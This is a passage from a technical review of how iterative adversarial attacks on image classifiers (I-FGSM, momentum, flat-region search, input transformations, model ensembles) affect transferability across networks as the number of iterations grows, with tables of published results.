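Tramèr and colleagues compared the directions of the perturbations from a one-step and a multi-step attack using cosine similarity, which ignores length. The similarity would be 1 if the multi-step attack only produced a weaker copy of the one-step perturbation. On an ordinary Inception v3, it averaged 0.13.

A similarity of 0.13 is far above chance, since two random perturbations of a picture that size would have a similarity of about 0.002. But if every pixel moved by the same amount in both attacks, 0.13 would mean that they moved only 56.5% of the pixels in the same direction. On an adversarially trained Inception v3, the similarity was 0.02. Tramèr and colleagues were testing how close to linear the loss is, and they did not connect the similarity with transfer. It shows that the later steps change the direction of the perturbation, as they do in the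 toy case, where the similarity between one full step and twenty small ones is 0.44. It does not show that the new direction is worse for another model.

A better test would keep the step size α fixed and continue the attack after the realised perturbation size settles. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022) did this in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, using 10 to 400 iterations with a budget of 16 and a step size of 2. If gradient signs were random, the change to a pixel would reach its typical size well before the hundredth step, so any later change in transfer should come from the perturbation's direction.

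They report that success generally rose with more iterations in both untargeted and targeted attacks. With plain I-FGSM, it rose only up to a point. These are I-FGSM's targeted success rates for the four model pairs where it ever exceeded 2%.

| Source → target | 10 steps | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 0.9% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
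| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 1.8% | 6.5% | 5.6% | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-16 | 0.6% | 3.8% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 2.9% |

All four transfer rates are lower after 400 steps than after 100. The drops are small, between 3 and 15 images in a thousand, but they are in the direction expected if more iterations fit the source model too closely, and a shrinking perturbation is unlikely to have caused them.

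Transfer shows no sign of collapsing in the untargeted attack. After 400 steps on ResNet-50, plain I-FGSM fooled DenseNet-121 on 79.2% of images, VGG-16 on 78.0% and Inception v3 on 34.6%. These rates are within four percentage points of what Zhang, Benz and colleagues got for the same pairs with only 20 steps of size 4, although their copies of the networks may differ. The strong claim that transfer keeps falling as the attack runs longer looks wrong for untargeted I-FGSM with an adequate step size on these models.

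The remaining, weaker claim is that later steps raise the source model's loss a great deal but help little, or slightly hurt, on other models. The explanations below are attempts to account for this effect, though most were meant for the steeper drop in transfer seen in sweeps that set α = ε/T.

### Pockets that only the source model has

Dong and colleagues attribute the overfitting to the shape of the source model's loss. Liu and colleagues' plots show that different networks' decision boundaries roughly line up, but also that correctly labeled regions contain small pockets of wrong labels, which another network may not have. FGSM takes one large step and often misses the source model's weak spots, which Dong and colleagues call underfitting. I-FGSM follows the steepest direction from each new point, so it can get stuck in one of these pockets, which they call poor local maxima.

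A "poor" maximum must be one whose adversarial examples transfer poorly. I-FGSM fooled its source model on nearly every image in the tests, and Mądry and colleagues' random starts all ended at almost the same loss. An attack stuck at a maximum with a low source loss would not produce these results.

If pockets are specific to one network, an attacker who computes the image on several networks at once should avoid most of them, because pockets in different networks will rarely coincide. The ensemble experiment is consistent with this, since I-FGSM overtook FGSM once Dong and colleagues used three source models. The size explanation could also account for the result, because averaging several models may steady the gradient, so that fewer steps cancel. Dong and colleagues' figures can't rule that out.

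The experiments in their appendix show a less clear pattern. They limit the L2 norm of the change instead of the change to each pixel value, and compute each adversarial image on six models with either a one-step or an iterative attack.

| Unseen target model | One step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 52.7% | 65.3% |
| Inception v4 | 49.3% | 56.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 50.4% | 54.3% |
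| ResNet-152 | 46.6% | 44.7% |
| Defended Inception v3 (3 models) | 35.4% | 29.5% |
| Defended Inception v3 (4 models) | 37.5% | 36.4% |
| Defended Inception-ResNet v2 | 32.4% | 19.9% |

The iterative attack transfers better than the one-step attack to the three undefended Inception networks but worse to the other four targets, so using six source models was evidently not enough to remove the one-step attack's advantage everywhere. Most of the undefended source models were also Inception networks, which is consistent with the iterative attack fitting features shared by that family. The results on defended models under this kind of budget are the reverse of those under a per-pixel limit, where I-FGSM beat FGSM on all three.

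The other test is how much an attack changes direction between steps, since it should turn more if it enters pockets than if it avoids them. Dong and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between successive perturbations over 1,000 images and found it higher with momentum, the variant that also transfers better. But they add that steadier steps also make the L2 norm of the change larger, "which may be helpful for the transferability". Their measurement therefore fits both explanations, that momentum avoids pockets and that it produces a larger change.

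### Narrow peaks and the dispute over flatness

Qin and colleagues attribute this overfitting to attacks that settle on narrow peaks in the source model's loss. An attack searches the allowed images for one with high loss, but another model's loss surface is slightly different, as if it had been shifted. An image on a narrow peak may have low loss after the shift, while an image on a broad plateau still has high loss. I-FGSM uses only the loss at the image itself, so it can't distinguish a peak from a plateau.

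If this explanation is right, an attack that seeks regions where the source model's loss is high and flat should transfer better than plain I-FGSM at the same budget and iteration count. Qin and colleagues built an attack that, before each step, searches for the nearby point where the attack works worst and takes the gradient there. To check for flatness, they moved the finished images in random directions and found that the source loss changed less than it did around I-FGSM images. The table gives the untargeted success rates after 400 steps, averaged over three target models for each source.

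| Source model | Plain I-FGSM | With the search for flat ground |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.9% | 79.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 73.0% | 82.0% |
| Inception v3 | 51.8% | 62.9% |
| VGG-16 | 41.6% | 42.8% |

The method produced large gains from the first three sources but added only about one point from VGG-16, and it lowered the VGG-16 to ResNet-50 rate by 0.7 points. In Wu and colleagues' test, VGG networks were also the sources from which I-FGSM with longer steps still transferred less well than FGSM, so these older networks may have differently shaped loss surfaces. Seeking flat regions of the loss surface did help when the attack also used momentum, raising the VGG-16 to ResNet-50 rate from 62.5% to 76.2%.

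In these results, flatter images transfer better in most cases. The comparison does not show whether extra steps lead to narrower peaks, because both attacks ran for the same 400 steps. A proper test would be to plot flatness against T and check whether flatness declines where transfer does.

In 2024, Fan, Li and colleagues, in *Transferability Bound Theory*, questioned whether flatness guarantees transfer at all. They start from the gap between the two models' losses on an image z,

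$$D(z) = J_t(z) - J_s(z)$$

and derive an upper limit on its average squared size for a perturbation δ:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}\,D(x+\delta)^2 \;\le\; & \mathbb{E}\big[D(x)^2 + C\lVert\delta\rVert^2\lVert\nabla D(x)\rVert^2\big] \\ & + (1+C)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\delta\rVert^2\lVert\nabla J_s(x+\delta)\rVert^2\big] \\ & + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\delta\rVert^2 \textstyle\sum_i |\partial_i^2 J_s(x+\delta)|\big]\end{aligned}$$

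The number C lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how natural images are distributed. The first line on the right measures how much the models already differ on the clean image, a difference the attacker can't change by choosing a different direction. The second line measures the slope of the source loss at the adversarial image, and the third measures its curvature there, or how fast the slope changes with each pixel value.

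Fan and colleagues equate flatness with a small slope. A small slope lowers the second line but does not limit the third, so an image that is flat in this sense can still have high curvature and a large gap. For example, the slope is zero at the top of any smooth peak, whether the peak is sharp or gentle.

The objection applies to attacks that reduce the slope at the image itself. It is much weaker against Qin and colleagues' method, which looks for the worst point up to 12 units away in any pixel value and so would detect a narrow spike in the loss. Fan and colleagues propose penalising the slope at random points around the image, which in effect also favours a flat neighbourhood. The two groups disagree more about definitions than about what an attacker should do.

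The bound holds only for small perturbations and for source models built like a ResNet, and it assumes that the target's loss on an adversarial image never exceeds the source's. All three lines grow with the square of the perturbation's length, so the bound always worsens as the perturbation gets longer, although longer perturbations transfer better in practice. The bound limits the gap between the models, and a longer perturbation can widen that gap while still raising the target's loss enough to fool it.

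### Pixels that only work together

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, approach the problem through game theory. They treat each pixel, or each patch of the image, as a player and the rise in the source loss as the reward the players earn together. Let v(S) be the rise in loss when the attacker changes only the patches in the set S. The interaction between patches a and b is

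$$I_{ab} = \mathbb{E}_S\big\{[v(S\cup\{a,b\}) - v(S\cup\{a\})] - [v(S\cup\{b\}) - v(S)]\big\}$$

where the average runs over sets S of other patches. The formula asks how much more patch b contributes when patch a has also changed. Take an image with only two patches, where changing either one raises the loss by 1 and changing both raises it by 5. The interaction is (5 − 1) − (1 − 0) = 3. A perturbation with large interactions depends on many patches acting in concert, and it seems plausible that another network would not reward the same combinations.

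Their main theorem is that a multi-step attack produces perturbations with a total interaction at least as large as a one-step attack does. The proof replaces the loss with its second-order approximation around the clean image, in which the total is

$$\sum_{a,b} I_{ab} = \delta^{\top} H \delta$$

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and the sum includes each patch's interaction with itself. H has certain special directions, its eigenvectors, along which the loss curves independently of the others. If the clean gradient has a component γ along such a direction and the curvature there is λ, one step of strength β moves the image by βγ. A great many tiny steps with the same total strength move it by

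$$\gamma\,\frac{e^{\beta\lambda} - 1}{\lambda}$$

The exponential arises because each small step along a curved direction makes the gradient there larger, so the next step is longer. In the toy case, d₂ is such a direction, with γ = 0.2 and λ = 4. At a total strength of 0.7, one step gives d₂ = 0.14 and many tiny steps give 0.77, while d₁ is 0.7 either way. The total interaction in the toy case is 4d₂², which is 0.15 after one full step of length 1 and about 3.7 after the twenty small steps in the table.

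The comparison between single-step and multi-step attacks depends on how they are matched. Zhang, Wang and colleagues give the single step either the same strength as all the small steps together or the same L2 norm as the multi-step perturbation. Under equal strength, the multi-step perturbation is at least as long as the single-step one, because the exponential factor is never below 1 when the curvature is zero or positive. The opposite happens with I-FGSM at α = ε/T. The results differ because the proof follows the raw gradient, without the sign function or clipping.

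The omission matters because total interaction grows with the square of the perturbation's length. If an I-FGSM perturbation were a third as long as FGSM's and pointed in the same direction, it would have a ninth of the interaction. In an ordinary test with ten equal steps, I-FGSM could therefore have smaller interactions than FGSM and still transfer worse. The version with equal norms is the relevant one for overfitting because it compares only the perturbations' directions.

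The link between interactions and transfer is less well supported. The researchers propose that transfer falls as interactions rise, partly because multi-step attacks have been found to transfer worse than one-step attacks, so the theorem can't serve as independent evidence for that finding. They also argue that the source model's second-choice label matters. If a source model thinks a picture of a cat could almost be a dog, the attack will push the picture towards "dog", which has little effect on a target model that rates "horse" second. If the source model spreads its remaining confidence evenly over similar categories, the attack mostly weakens "cat", which works against every model. Under further assumptions, they prove that an even spread goes with smaller interactions.

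The argument fits the 2016 experiments, where extra steps seemed to reduce transfer more when the attack targeted a specific label.

Their direct test used 50 ImageNet images and pairs of ResNets and DenseNets. They varied the settings of an optimisation attack, stopped every run at the same L2 norm, and measured how far each perturbation moved the target model's scores towards a wrong label. Perturbations with larger interactions on the source model moved the target less, and the correlation was strong for every pair. This is a cleaner test than the iteration sweeps because the norms were equal, so size can't explain the result. But they varied the weight and type of the size penalty, not the number of steps.

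### Gradients taken far from the photograph

The 2023 paper with the ResNet-18 sweep proposes the simplest explanation, that directions computed near the clean image transfer better than those computed further away. It argues that all steps in a run have the same length, so they can differ only in direction, and if adding steps lowers transfer, the later directions must be worse. But later steps can partly cancel earlier ones, so transfer may instead fall because the total perturbation is smaller.

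The proposed explanation is that networks trained on the same photographs tend to rely on similar features of those photographs, but training has not made them respond alike to altered images, which are unlike anything in their training data. As the attack proceeds, the image drifts further from real photographs, and the source model's gradient increasingly reflects features specific to that model. To illustrate this, the researchers drew the perturbation that each of ten steps added to one picture. The regions that changed strongly shifted from step to step. For example, a table in the picture received large changes in some steps but not in others.

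If this assumption is right, giving early gradients more weight should improve transfer. The unequal-step schedules did this but gained little. The researchers attributed the small gain to the last steps becoming too small to contribute. They may be right, but the test still did not confirm the assumption.

Two results from other groups are more direct evidence against the idea that gradients get steadily worse with distance from the clean image. Petrov and Hospedales' I-FGSM computed its later gradients far outside the final limit and still beat FGSM, which uses only the clean gradient, at limits of 20 and 30. Maho and colleagues' directions worked about equally well whichever budget they came from, but if the idea were right, the directions from the smallest budget should have worked best. Those tests used attacks built for transfer, which may be affected less by the drift than plain I-FGSM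 is.

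## Update rules that hold transfer up over many iterations

At each step, plain I-FGSM computes one gradient on one source model at one image, then moves each pixel value by α in the direction of the gradient's sign. If that gradient reflects a quirk of the source model, nothing in the update corrects for it. Researchers have tried to correct for it by combining the gradient with others from earlier steps, other source models, altered copies of the image, or nearby points where the attack works less well.

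A new update rule can raise transfer rates at every iteration count T but still let them decline as T grows, or it can delay or stop the decline. Distinguishing these effects requires results at several iteration counts, which are scarce. Liang and Pun (2025) point out in *Dynamic Parameter Optimization for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks* that attack papers usually compare methods at 10, 16 or 30 iterations.

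### Momentum

In MI-FGSM, Dong and colleagues keep a running sum g of past gradients. The attack starts with g₀ = 0 and repeats two updates:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t, y)\rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The attack first divides the new gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Dong and colleagues did this because the gradient's scale varies between iterations, so a single large gradient could otherwise outweigh the rest. The attack then multiplies the running sum of past gradients by the decay factor μ and adds the normalized gradient. Finally, it moves each pixel by α = ε/T in the direction of the sum's sign. With μ = 0, the sum holds only the latest gradient, and the attack is I-FGSM.

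If the pixel whose gradient signs repeat plus, plus, minus has a gradient of the same size at every step, its running sum with μ = 1 goes 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 3. The sum stays positive, so every step raises the pixel value, which ends 16 above where it started at a budget of 16. I-FGSM raises it by only 5.3. With μ = 0.5, the sum goes 1, 1.5, −0.25, so the third step still lowers the value and the pixel moves as it does under I-FGSM. For this pattern, momentum changes the result only when μ² + μ exceeds 1, which happens above a μ of about 0.62.

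A very large μ makes the attack behave much like FGSM. With μ = 2 and gradients of equal size, the first gradient always outweighs all the later ones combined, so every step repeats the first and the attack ends at the FGSM image. Real gradients vary in size, so the match would only be approximate. Raising μ from 0 to 2 therefore moves the attack from I-FGSM most of the way to FGSM. Dong and colleagues tested this range in steps of 0.1, using ten iterations on Inception v3. Success on each unseen model rose to a single peak near μ = 1, where all past gradients count equally, and then fell.

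These are the success rates at a budget of 16 with ten iterations and μ = 1, for images made on Inception v3.

| Target model | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Defended Inception v3 (3 models) | 11.3% | 7.5% | 15.1% |
| Defended Inception-ResNet v2 | 4.8% | 4.1% | 7.8% |

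Across the four source models, MI-FGSM beat both older attacks on all 24 transfers.

In Dong and colleagues' sweep of T from 1 to 10, the transfer rate on Inception v4 fell from about 28% to about 23% with I-FGSM but rose to about 49% with MI-FGSM, which adds momentum. Both attacks start at the same rate because, if α = ε/T, both are FGSM at T = 1.

Dong and colleagues explain MI-FGSM's transfer by its steadier direction and the larger L2 norm that comes with it, but the two are hard to separate in this test. The larger norm could explain much of MI-FGSM's advantage over I-FGSM. It can't be the only cause, because MI-FGSM also beats FGSM, which uses a full-size perturbation, by 20 points on Inception v4.

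A longer run with a bigger step gives a fairer comparison of update directions. Qin and colleagues ran both attacks for 400 steps of size 2 at a budget of 16. Momentum raised the average untargeted success over twelve pairs of models from 57.6% to 65.9%. The gain was largest from ResNet-50 to Inception v3 (34.6% to 50.3%) and under 3 points from DenseNet-121 to VGG-16, where plain I-FGSM already reached 85.1%. These gains are much smaller than the doubling in the ten-step test. The networks differ between the two papers, but momentum's advantage in the ten-step test plausibly came partly from using more of the budget and partly from a better direction.

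Later work found that transfer rates can still fall over many iterations when an attack uses momentum. In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) computed adversarial images on ResNet-50 at a budget of 16 and tested them on Inception v3. I-FGSM's transfer rate peaked at 37.1% with two iterations and dropped to 15.5% with twenty. MI-FGSM, which adds momentum, was steadier but also got worse in longer runs. They tracked the loss on ResNet-50 and on an unseen transformer-based network, Visformer-Small, and reported overfitting in both attacks.

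In runs with α = ε/T, momentum delays the decline in transfer and makes it gentler. It is less clear whether transfer declines with a fixed step size. Qin and colleagues' MI-FGSM reached a 50.3% transfer rate from ResNet-50 to Inception v3 after 400 steps, compared with 36.3% for Tao and colleagues' version after ten steps of size 1.6. The two groups may have used different copies of the networks, so the difference is only suggestive.

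### Changing the step size during the run

Tao and colleagues attribute the decline to the sign function. The sign of a pixel's gradient gᵢ equals gᵢ/|gᵢ|, so a step of α along the sign is the same as a step along the raw gradient with step size α/|gᵢ|. As the image approaches a maximum of the loss, the gradient shrinks and this effective step size grows. Under standard optimisation theory, step sizes should instead start large and shrink.

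Their method, MDCS, gives each pixel value its own factor dᵢ, which can only shrink:

$$d_{t,i} = \min\left(\frac{1}{|g_{t+1,i}|},\; d_{t-1,i}\right), \qquad x_{t+1,i} = \mathrm{Clip}\{x_{t,i} + \alpha_t\, d_{t,i}\, g_{t+1,i}\}$$

Here g is the running sum from MI-FGSM. Once the sum has grown past 1, a pixel value moves the full step only when its sum is the largest so far, and it moves half a step if the sum has dropped to half its peak. For the plus, plus, minus pixel, the first six steps have relative lengths 1, 1, 1/2, 1, 1 and 2/3, while MI-FGSM takes six full steps. A pixel whose gradient keeps reversing moves less and less.

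(This description assumes gradient entries with an average size of about 1. The published algorithm divides by the L1 norm, which would make the average entry for a photograph smaller than a hundred-thousandth. Since d starts at 1 and can't grow, the image would then hardly move. The experiments presumably scaled the gradient in some other way.)

With ten iterations on ResNet-50, adding MDCS to MI-FGSM raised success on six unseen networks by an average of 4.2 points. The gain was 7.8 points on VGG-16 but only 0.2 on PiT-B, a vision transformer. Tao and colleagues then varied the number of iterations, using ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16 as sources, and found that transfer stayed steadier with MDCS than with MI-FGSM. When they added MDCS to MEF, an attack that searches for flat regions of the loss, success rose slightly on four networks but fell from 65.3% to 58.7% on ViT-B/16.

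The gains are hard to credit to the decay alone, because the starting step was also longer. Tao and colleagues set it to εγ/T, with γ between 2 and 4, so at ten iterations it was 3.2 to 6.4, while MI-FGSM used its standard 1.6. Zhang, Benz and colleagues had already shown that a longer step improves transfer without any decay. In Tao and colleagues' test, success rose with γ and levelled off once γ passed 2. MI-FGSM with a step two to four times as long would have been a useful control.

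They also proved that MDCS with momentum converges. If the source model's loss is concave within the budget, its value at the average of the images along the path comes within a constant times 1/√T of the maximum. In the previous section's toy case, the image with the highest source loss barely affects the target, so convergence alone gives no reason to expect transfer. The proof also uses an overall step that shrinks as 1/√t, whereas the experiments kept α constant within each run and let only d shrink.

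*Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example* (2023) goes the other way and makes the steps grow. Its earlier test of shrinking steps had helped only a little. The new method keeps two copies of the image. One copy, the decoy, follows I-FGSM with small steps that gradually lengthen, so it stays near the original photograph for much of the run. The other copy, the dual example, is the one the attacker submits. It takes steps of the same lengths, but along the sign of the average of all the gradients computed at the decoy so far:

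$$m_{t+1} = \frac{t\, m_t + \nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{t+1}, \qquad x^{dual}_{t+1} = x^{dual}_t + \alpha_t \cdot \mathrm{sign}(m_{t+1})$$

Because an average and a sum have the same sign, the dual example moves much as MI-FGSM does with μ = 1, except that the gradients come from the decoy and the attack does not normalise them. The results fit that comparison. The method raised I-FGSM's average success by 19.4 points to 92.5%, though this average seems to include the source models. MI-FGSM, which already sums its gradients, gained less, but at least 5.5 points.

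The growing steps probably matter less than the averaging. Of four increasing step-size schedules tested on ResNet-18, the exponential one, which changes step length most abruptly, did worst, and the logarithmic one, which changes it most gently, did best. All the tests of the full method used ten iterations, so they show a higher success rate at T = 10 but not whether transfer would hold up at 50 or 100.

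### Several source models at once

Averaging over time can't remove a quirk that the source model shows at every step. A second source model without that quirk can. With K source models, the average of the logits that Dong and colleagues attacked is

$$l(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, l_k(x)$$

where l_k(x) holds the logits of model k and the weights w_k add up to 1. They then computed the ordinary cross-entropy loss from l(x). They compared this with averaging the models' predicted probabilities and with averaging their losses. These are the results when the source models were Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-152 and the target was Inception v3, at a budget of 16 with ten iterations for the iterative attacks.

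| What the attack averages | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 45.7% | 72.1% | 87.9% |
| Probabilities | 42.7% | 62.7% | 83.3% |
| Losses | 42.2% | 63.1% | 81.9% |

Averaging the logits worked best for every attack and every held-out model. Dong and colleagues attribute this to logits preserving the fine detail of each model's output. A more specific reason may lie in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. For a single model, that gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of its logits, and the weights are close to zero while the model still gives the correct label a probability near 1. If an attack averages losses, the models it has not yet fooled therefore contribute least to the next step. Averaging the logits gives every model's logit gradients the same weights, so those models still affect the step.

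With several source models, I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM to all four held-out models under all three averaging methods, reversing the finding that one-step attacks transfer better. Compared with the best single source for each target, three sources raised FGSM's success by 9 to 12 points and I-FGSM's by 21 to 38.

Since FGSM is the T = 1 case, the transfer rate with three source models rises between one step and ten, whereas with one source it usually falls. On undefended models, then, using several sources removed the decline over that range without changing how the attack combines its steps.

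In the test with an L2 limit, plain iteration did worse than a single step on ResNet-152 and the three defended models, even with six source models. Adding momentum made iteration beat the single step on all four and raised its success on ResNet-152 from 44.7% to 81.4%. Because an L2 attack can rescale its steps to a fixed length, unused budget is a less likely reason for plain iteration's lower success here. Momentum therefore seems more likely to have helped on these targets by finding a better direction.

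Against the defended models under the usual per-pixel budget, MI-FGSM with six sources and 20 iterations succeeded on 37.6%, 40.3% and 23.3% of images, about twice I-FGSM's rates or slightly more. Tramèr and colleagues had argued that iterative attacks were a concern for their defence only if those attacks transferred, which they did in this test.

### Looking for flat ground

Qin and colleagues call their search for flat regions reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP). For an untargeted attack, it tries to solve

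$$\max_{\lVert x' - x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \min_{\lVert n\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon_n} J(x' + n,\, y)$$

The inner problem is to find the offset n, within ε_n of the current image x', that most weakens the attack. The attack approximates n with several small steps that lower the source loss, then updates x' using the gradient at x' + n.

Qin and colleagues allowed offsets of up to 12 for I-FGSM and 16 for MI-FGSM, in steps of 2, so each update needed six or eight extra gradients. With ResNet-50 as the source and Inception v3 as the target, the method raised success after 400 updates from 34.6% to 57.0% for I-FGSM and from 50.3% to 75.9% for MI-FGSM. Averaged over the twelve model pairs, it added about 9 percentage points to I-FGSM and 16.3 to MI-FGSM. If momentum and flat regions solved the same problem, the method should have added less to MI-FGSM, which already uses momentum, so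 they seem to solve different problems.

In Qin and colleagues' plots for targeted attacks, RAP trails the ordinary attack over the first iterations, then overtakes it and finishes much higher. They suggest that looking for a flat region is wasted effort until the image fools the source model, so their late-start version takes 100 ordinary steps first. This helped untargeted attacks a little, for example raising success with momentum on Inception v3 from 75.9% to 77.4%. It often helped targeted attacks, which take longer to succeed, more. With momentum, the late start raised the targeted success rate of ResNet-50 examples on DenseNet-121 from 17.5% to 29.6%.

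Untargeted transfer did not collapse between 10 and 400 iterations even with plain I-FGSM, so RAP mostly raises the level at which it settles. A test that stopped at ten iterations could miss much of that increase.

The method needs K + (K − K_LS)T' gradients per image, where K is the number of updates, K_LS is the update at which the inner steps start, and T' is the number of inner steps per update. With 400 updates and eight inner steps starting at update 100, that is 2,800 gradients, seven times as many as the ordinary attack. Extra plain steps would not be a good substitute, since I-FGSM's untargeted success is about the same after 400 steps as after 20.

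### Altered copies of the image, and how strongly to alter them

Training many source models costs more than altering one image many times. If an attacker shrinks a photograph at random before giving it to ResNet-50, the shrinking and the network together act as a slightly different classifier. Input-transformation attacks average the gradient over N random alterations:

$$\bar{g}_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J\big(f(\mathcal{T}_i(x_t)),\, y\big)$$

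Here 𝒯ᵢ is one random alteration, such as a shift, a rotation or added noise. In the common version, the average replaces the single gradient in MI-FGSM's update.

These attacks transfer well in long runs. In Qin and colleagues' 400-step tests, random resizing and padding raised I-FGSM's average transfer rate over the twelve pairs from 57.6% to 75.6%. Admix, which blends a faint picture from another category into each copy, reached 83.8%. Adding RAP to Admix raised the average another 6.3 points.

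Whether the curve still declines depends on how strongly the attack alters the image. Liang and Pun tested five kinds of alteration over 2 to 500 iterations at a budget of 16, always with α = ε/T and momentum. One test measured transfer from the transformer ViT-S/16 to a related network, XCiT-S. The attack resized each copy of the image by a random factor between z and 1, so a lower z meant a stronger alteration.

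| Strength of resizing | 2 iterations | 500 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (z = 0.9) | 57.0% | 55.9% |
| Strong (z = 0.5) | 59.9% | 71.2% |

The two settings were 3 points apart after two iterations and 15 points apart after 500, so a short run could make the choice between them seem unimportant. After 500 iterations, the weak alteration had left transfer slightly lower than at the start, while the strong one had kept it well above.

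In most of Liang and Pun's tests, the best strength grew with the number of iterations. At any given T, success first rose with strength and then fell. They explain this in terms of the classifiers that an altered source model could imitate. Mild alterations imitate a few realistic models. Stronger ones imitate more realistic models but also many that resemble nothing anyone would train, and those add noise to the gradient. With N copies per step, a 10-step attack uses 10N altered images and a 100-step attack uses 100N, so the longer attack averages out more of the noise and can tolerate stronger alterations. The explanation fits the results, but Liang and Pun did not test it separately.

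They then retuned four published attacks for each iteration count, choosing the settings on eight validation models and measuring success on eight others. The table shows two of the four attacks, with ResNet-50 as the source model. BSR cuts the image into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them.

| Attack | Settings | 2 iterations | 10 iterations | 50 iterations | 100 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
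| Admix | Published | 48.3% | 56.0% | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| Admix | Retuned for each T | 49.2% | 61.1% | 60.5% | 59.1% |
| BSR | Published | 64.5% | 81.8% | 86.8% | 87.5% |
| BSR | Retuned for each T | 65.6% | 83.4% | 89.2% | 90.7% |

Retuning raised Admix's transfer rate by 3 to 5 points from ten iterations onwards, but the rate still fell after ten. BSR's rate did not decline up to 100 iterations with either the published or the retuned settings, and the gain from retuning grew from 1.1 points at two iterations to 3.2 at 100. The best limit on the rotation angle was 20 degrees for two iterations, 40 for ten and 60 for 100, compared with 24 in the published version. BSR tuned for ten iterations therefore transfers less well at 100 than it could. With ViT-S/16 as the source, the best limit was 20 degrees at 2, 10 and 100 iterations and 40 at 50, so it did not grow steadily.

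Tuning an attack's strength on a few stand-in models can overfit to those models, just as computing the image on a single source model can overfit to that source. For STM, an attack that restyles the image, the settings chosen for 100 iterations on ResNet-50 raised success on the validation models by 0.5 points but lowered it on the other eight by 1.4.

Longer runs and better settings made little difference against adversarially trained targets. Liang and Pun tested eight recent ones, using ResNet-50 as the source. Going from 10 retuned iterations to 100 raised BSR's average success from 17.2% to 18.4% and STM's from 20.9% to 24.1%, while Admix's fell from 14.8% to 14.3%. Qin and colleagues found similarly small gains on a ResNet-50 trained against multi-step attacks. An attack with four source models, momentum, shifted and resized copies of the image, and 400 iterations succeeded 32.4% of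 the time, and adding a search for flat regions of the loss raised that to 34.4%.

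## Curves that rise, fall and cross, and what a single figure leaves out

A transfer rate measured after ten iterations is one point on a curve, and a reader can't tell from it alone whether the curve is still rising, has levelled off or is past its peak. Few papers report the rest of the curve. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers whose internals the attacker can't see. They could not point to a sweep longer than 30 iterations that gave results step by step, although Qin and colleagues had by then published success rates at five iteration counts from 10 to 400.

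The widest set of curves comes from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), who ran 18 iterative attacks for up to 100 iterations at a budget of 16 in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs that four networks classify correctly without perturbation. The three momentum attacks were MI-FGSM and two variants, NI-FGSM and PI-FGSM, which take each gradient slightly ahead of the current image. These attacks reached their best transfer within ten iterations, and further steps didn't improve it and sometimes reduced it. The other 15 attacks alter the input, disrupt the network's internal features or modify the source model. Their transfer rates rose more slowly, so the team ran them for 50 iterations to be sure they had converged.

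The table sorts the main published curves by shape.

| Shape | Attack and source model | Target | Step size | Course of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from the first steps | I-FGSM on Inception v3 (Dong and colleagues) | Inception v4 | ε/T | About 28% at 1 step, 23% at 10 |
| Falls from the first steps | I-FGSM on ResNet-50 (Tao and colleagues) | Inception v3 | ε/T | 37.1% at 2 steps, 15.5% at 20 |
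| Rises to a plateau | I-FGSM on ResNet-50 (Zhang, Benz and colleagues) | Undefended networks | Fixed | Passes FGSM, then levels off |
| Rises to a plateau | Block shuffling, retuned, on ResNet-50 (Liang and Pun) | Eight unseen networks | ε/T | 65.6% at 2 steps, 90.7% at 100 |
| Rises to a plateau | Attacks on altered copies of the image (Zhao and colleagues) | Undefended networks | Common defaults | Levels off by about 50 steps |
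| Rises, then falls | Momentum attacks (Zhao and colleagues) | Undefended networks | Common defaults | Peaks within 10 steps |
| Rises, then falls | Momentum with altered images, on Inception v3 (*New Iteration Framework*) | Three defended networks | Fixed | Falls in longer runs |
| Rises, then falls | SMIMI-FGSM, a momentum attack (Suya and colleagues) | Adversarially trained Inception v3 | One long run | Peaks near 10 steps |
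| Rises, then falls | Targeted I-FGSM on ResNet-50 (Qin and colleagues) | DenseNet-121 | Fixed at 2 | 0.9% at 10 steps, 5.5% at 300, 4.5% at 400 |

The curves that fall from the first steps all come from I-FGSM on one source model with a step of ε/T. Liang and Pun's block-shuffling attack also used a step of ε/T but kept improving up to 100 iterations, so this step size does not always produce a fall.

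The falls in transfer rate at a fixed step size are better evidence of source overfitting. They come from attacks on defended models, momentum attacks and a targeted attack. No paper in the table reports a large fall for plain untargeted I-FGSM with a fixed step size on an undefended target.

### One set of images, two curves

*Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* gives the clearest evidence that the target network affects the curve's shape. The team attacked Inception v3 with a combination of momentum, random resizing and gradient smoothing, which makes the perturbation less sensitive to small shifts. They tried ten fixed step sizes from 1.6 to 16 and tested the same altered images on three undefended networks and three trained with Tramèr and colleagues' defence.

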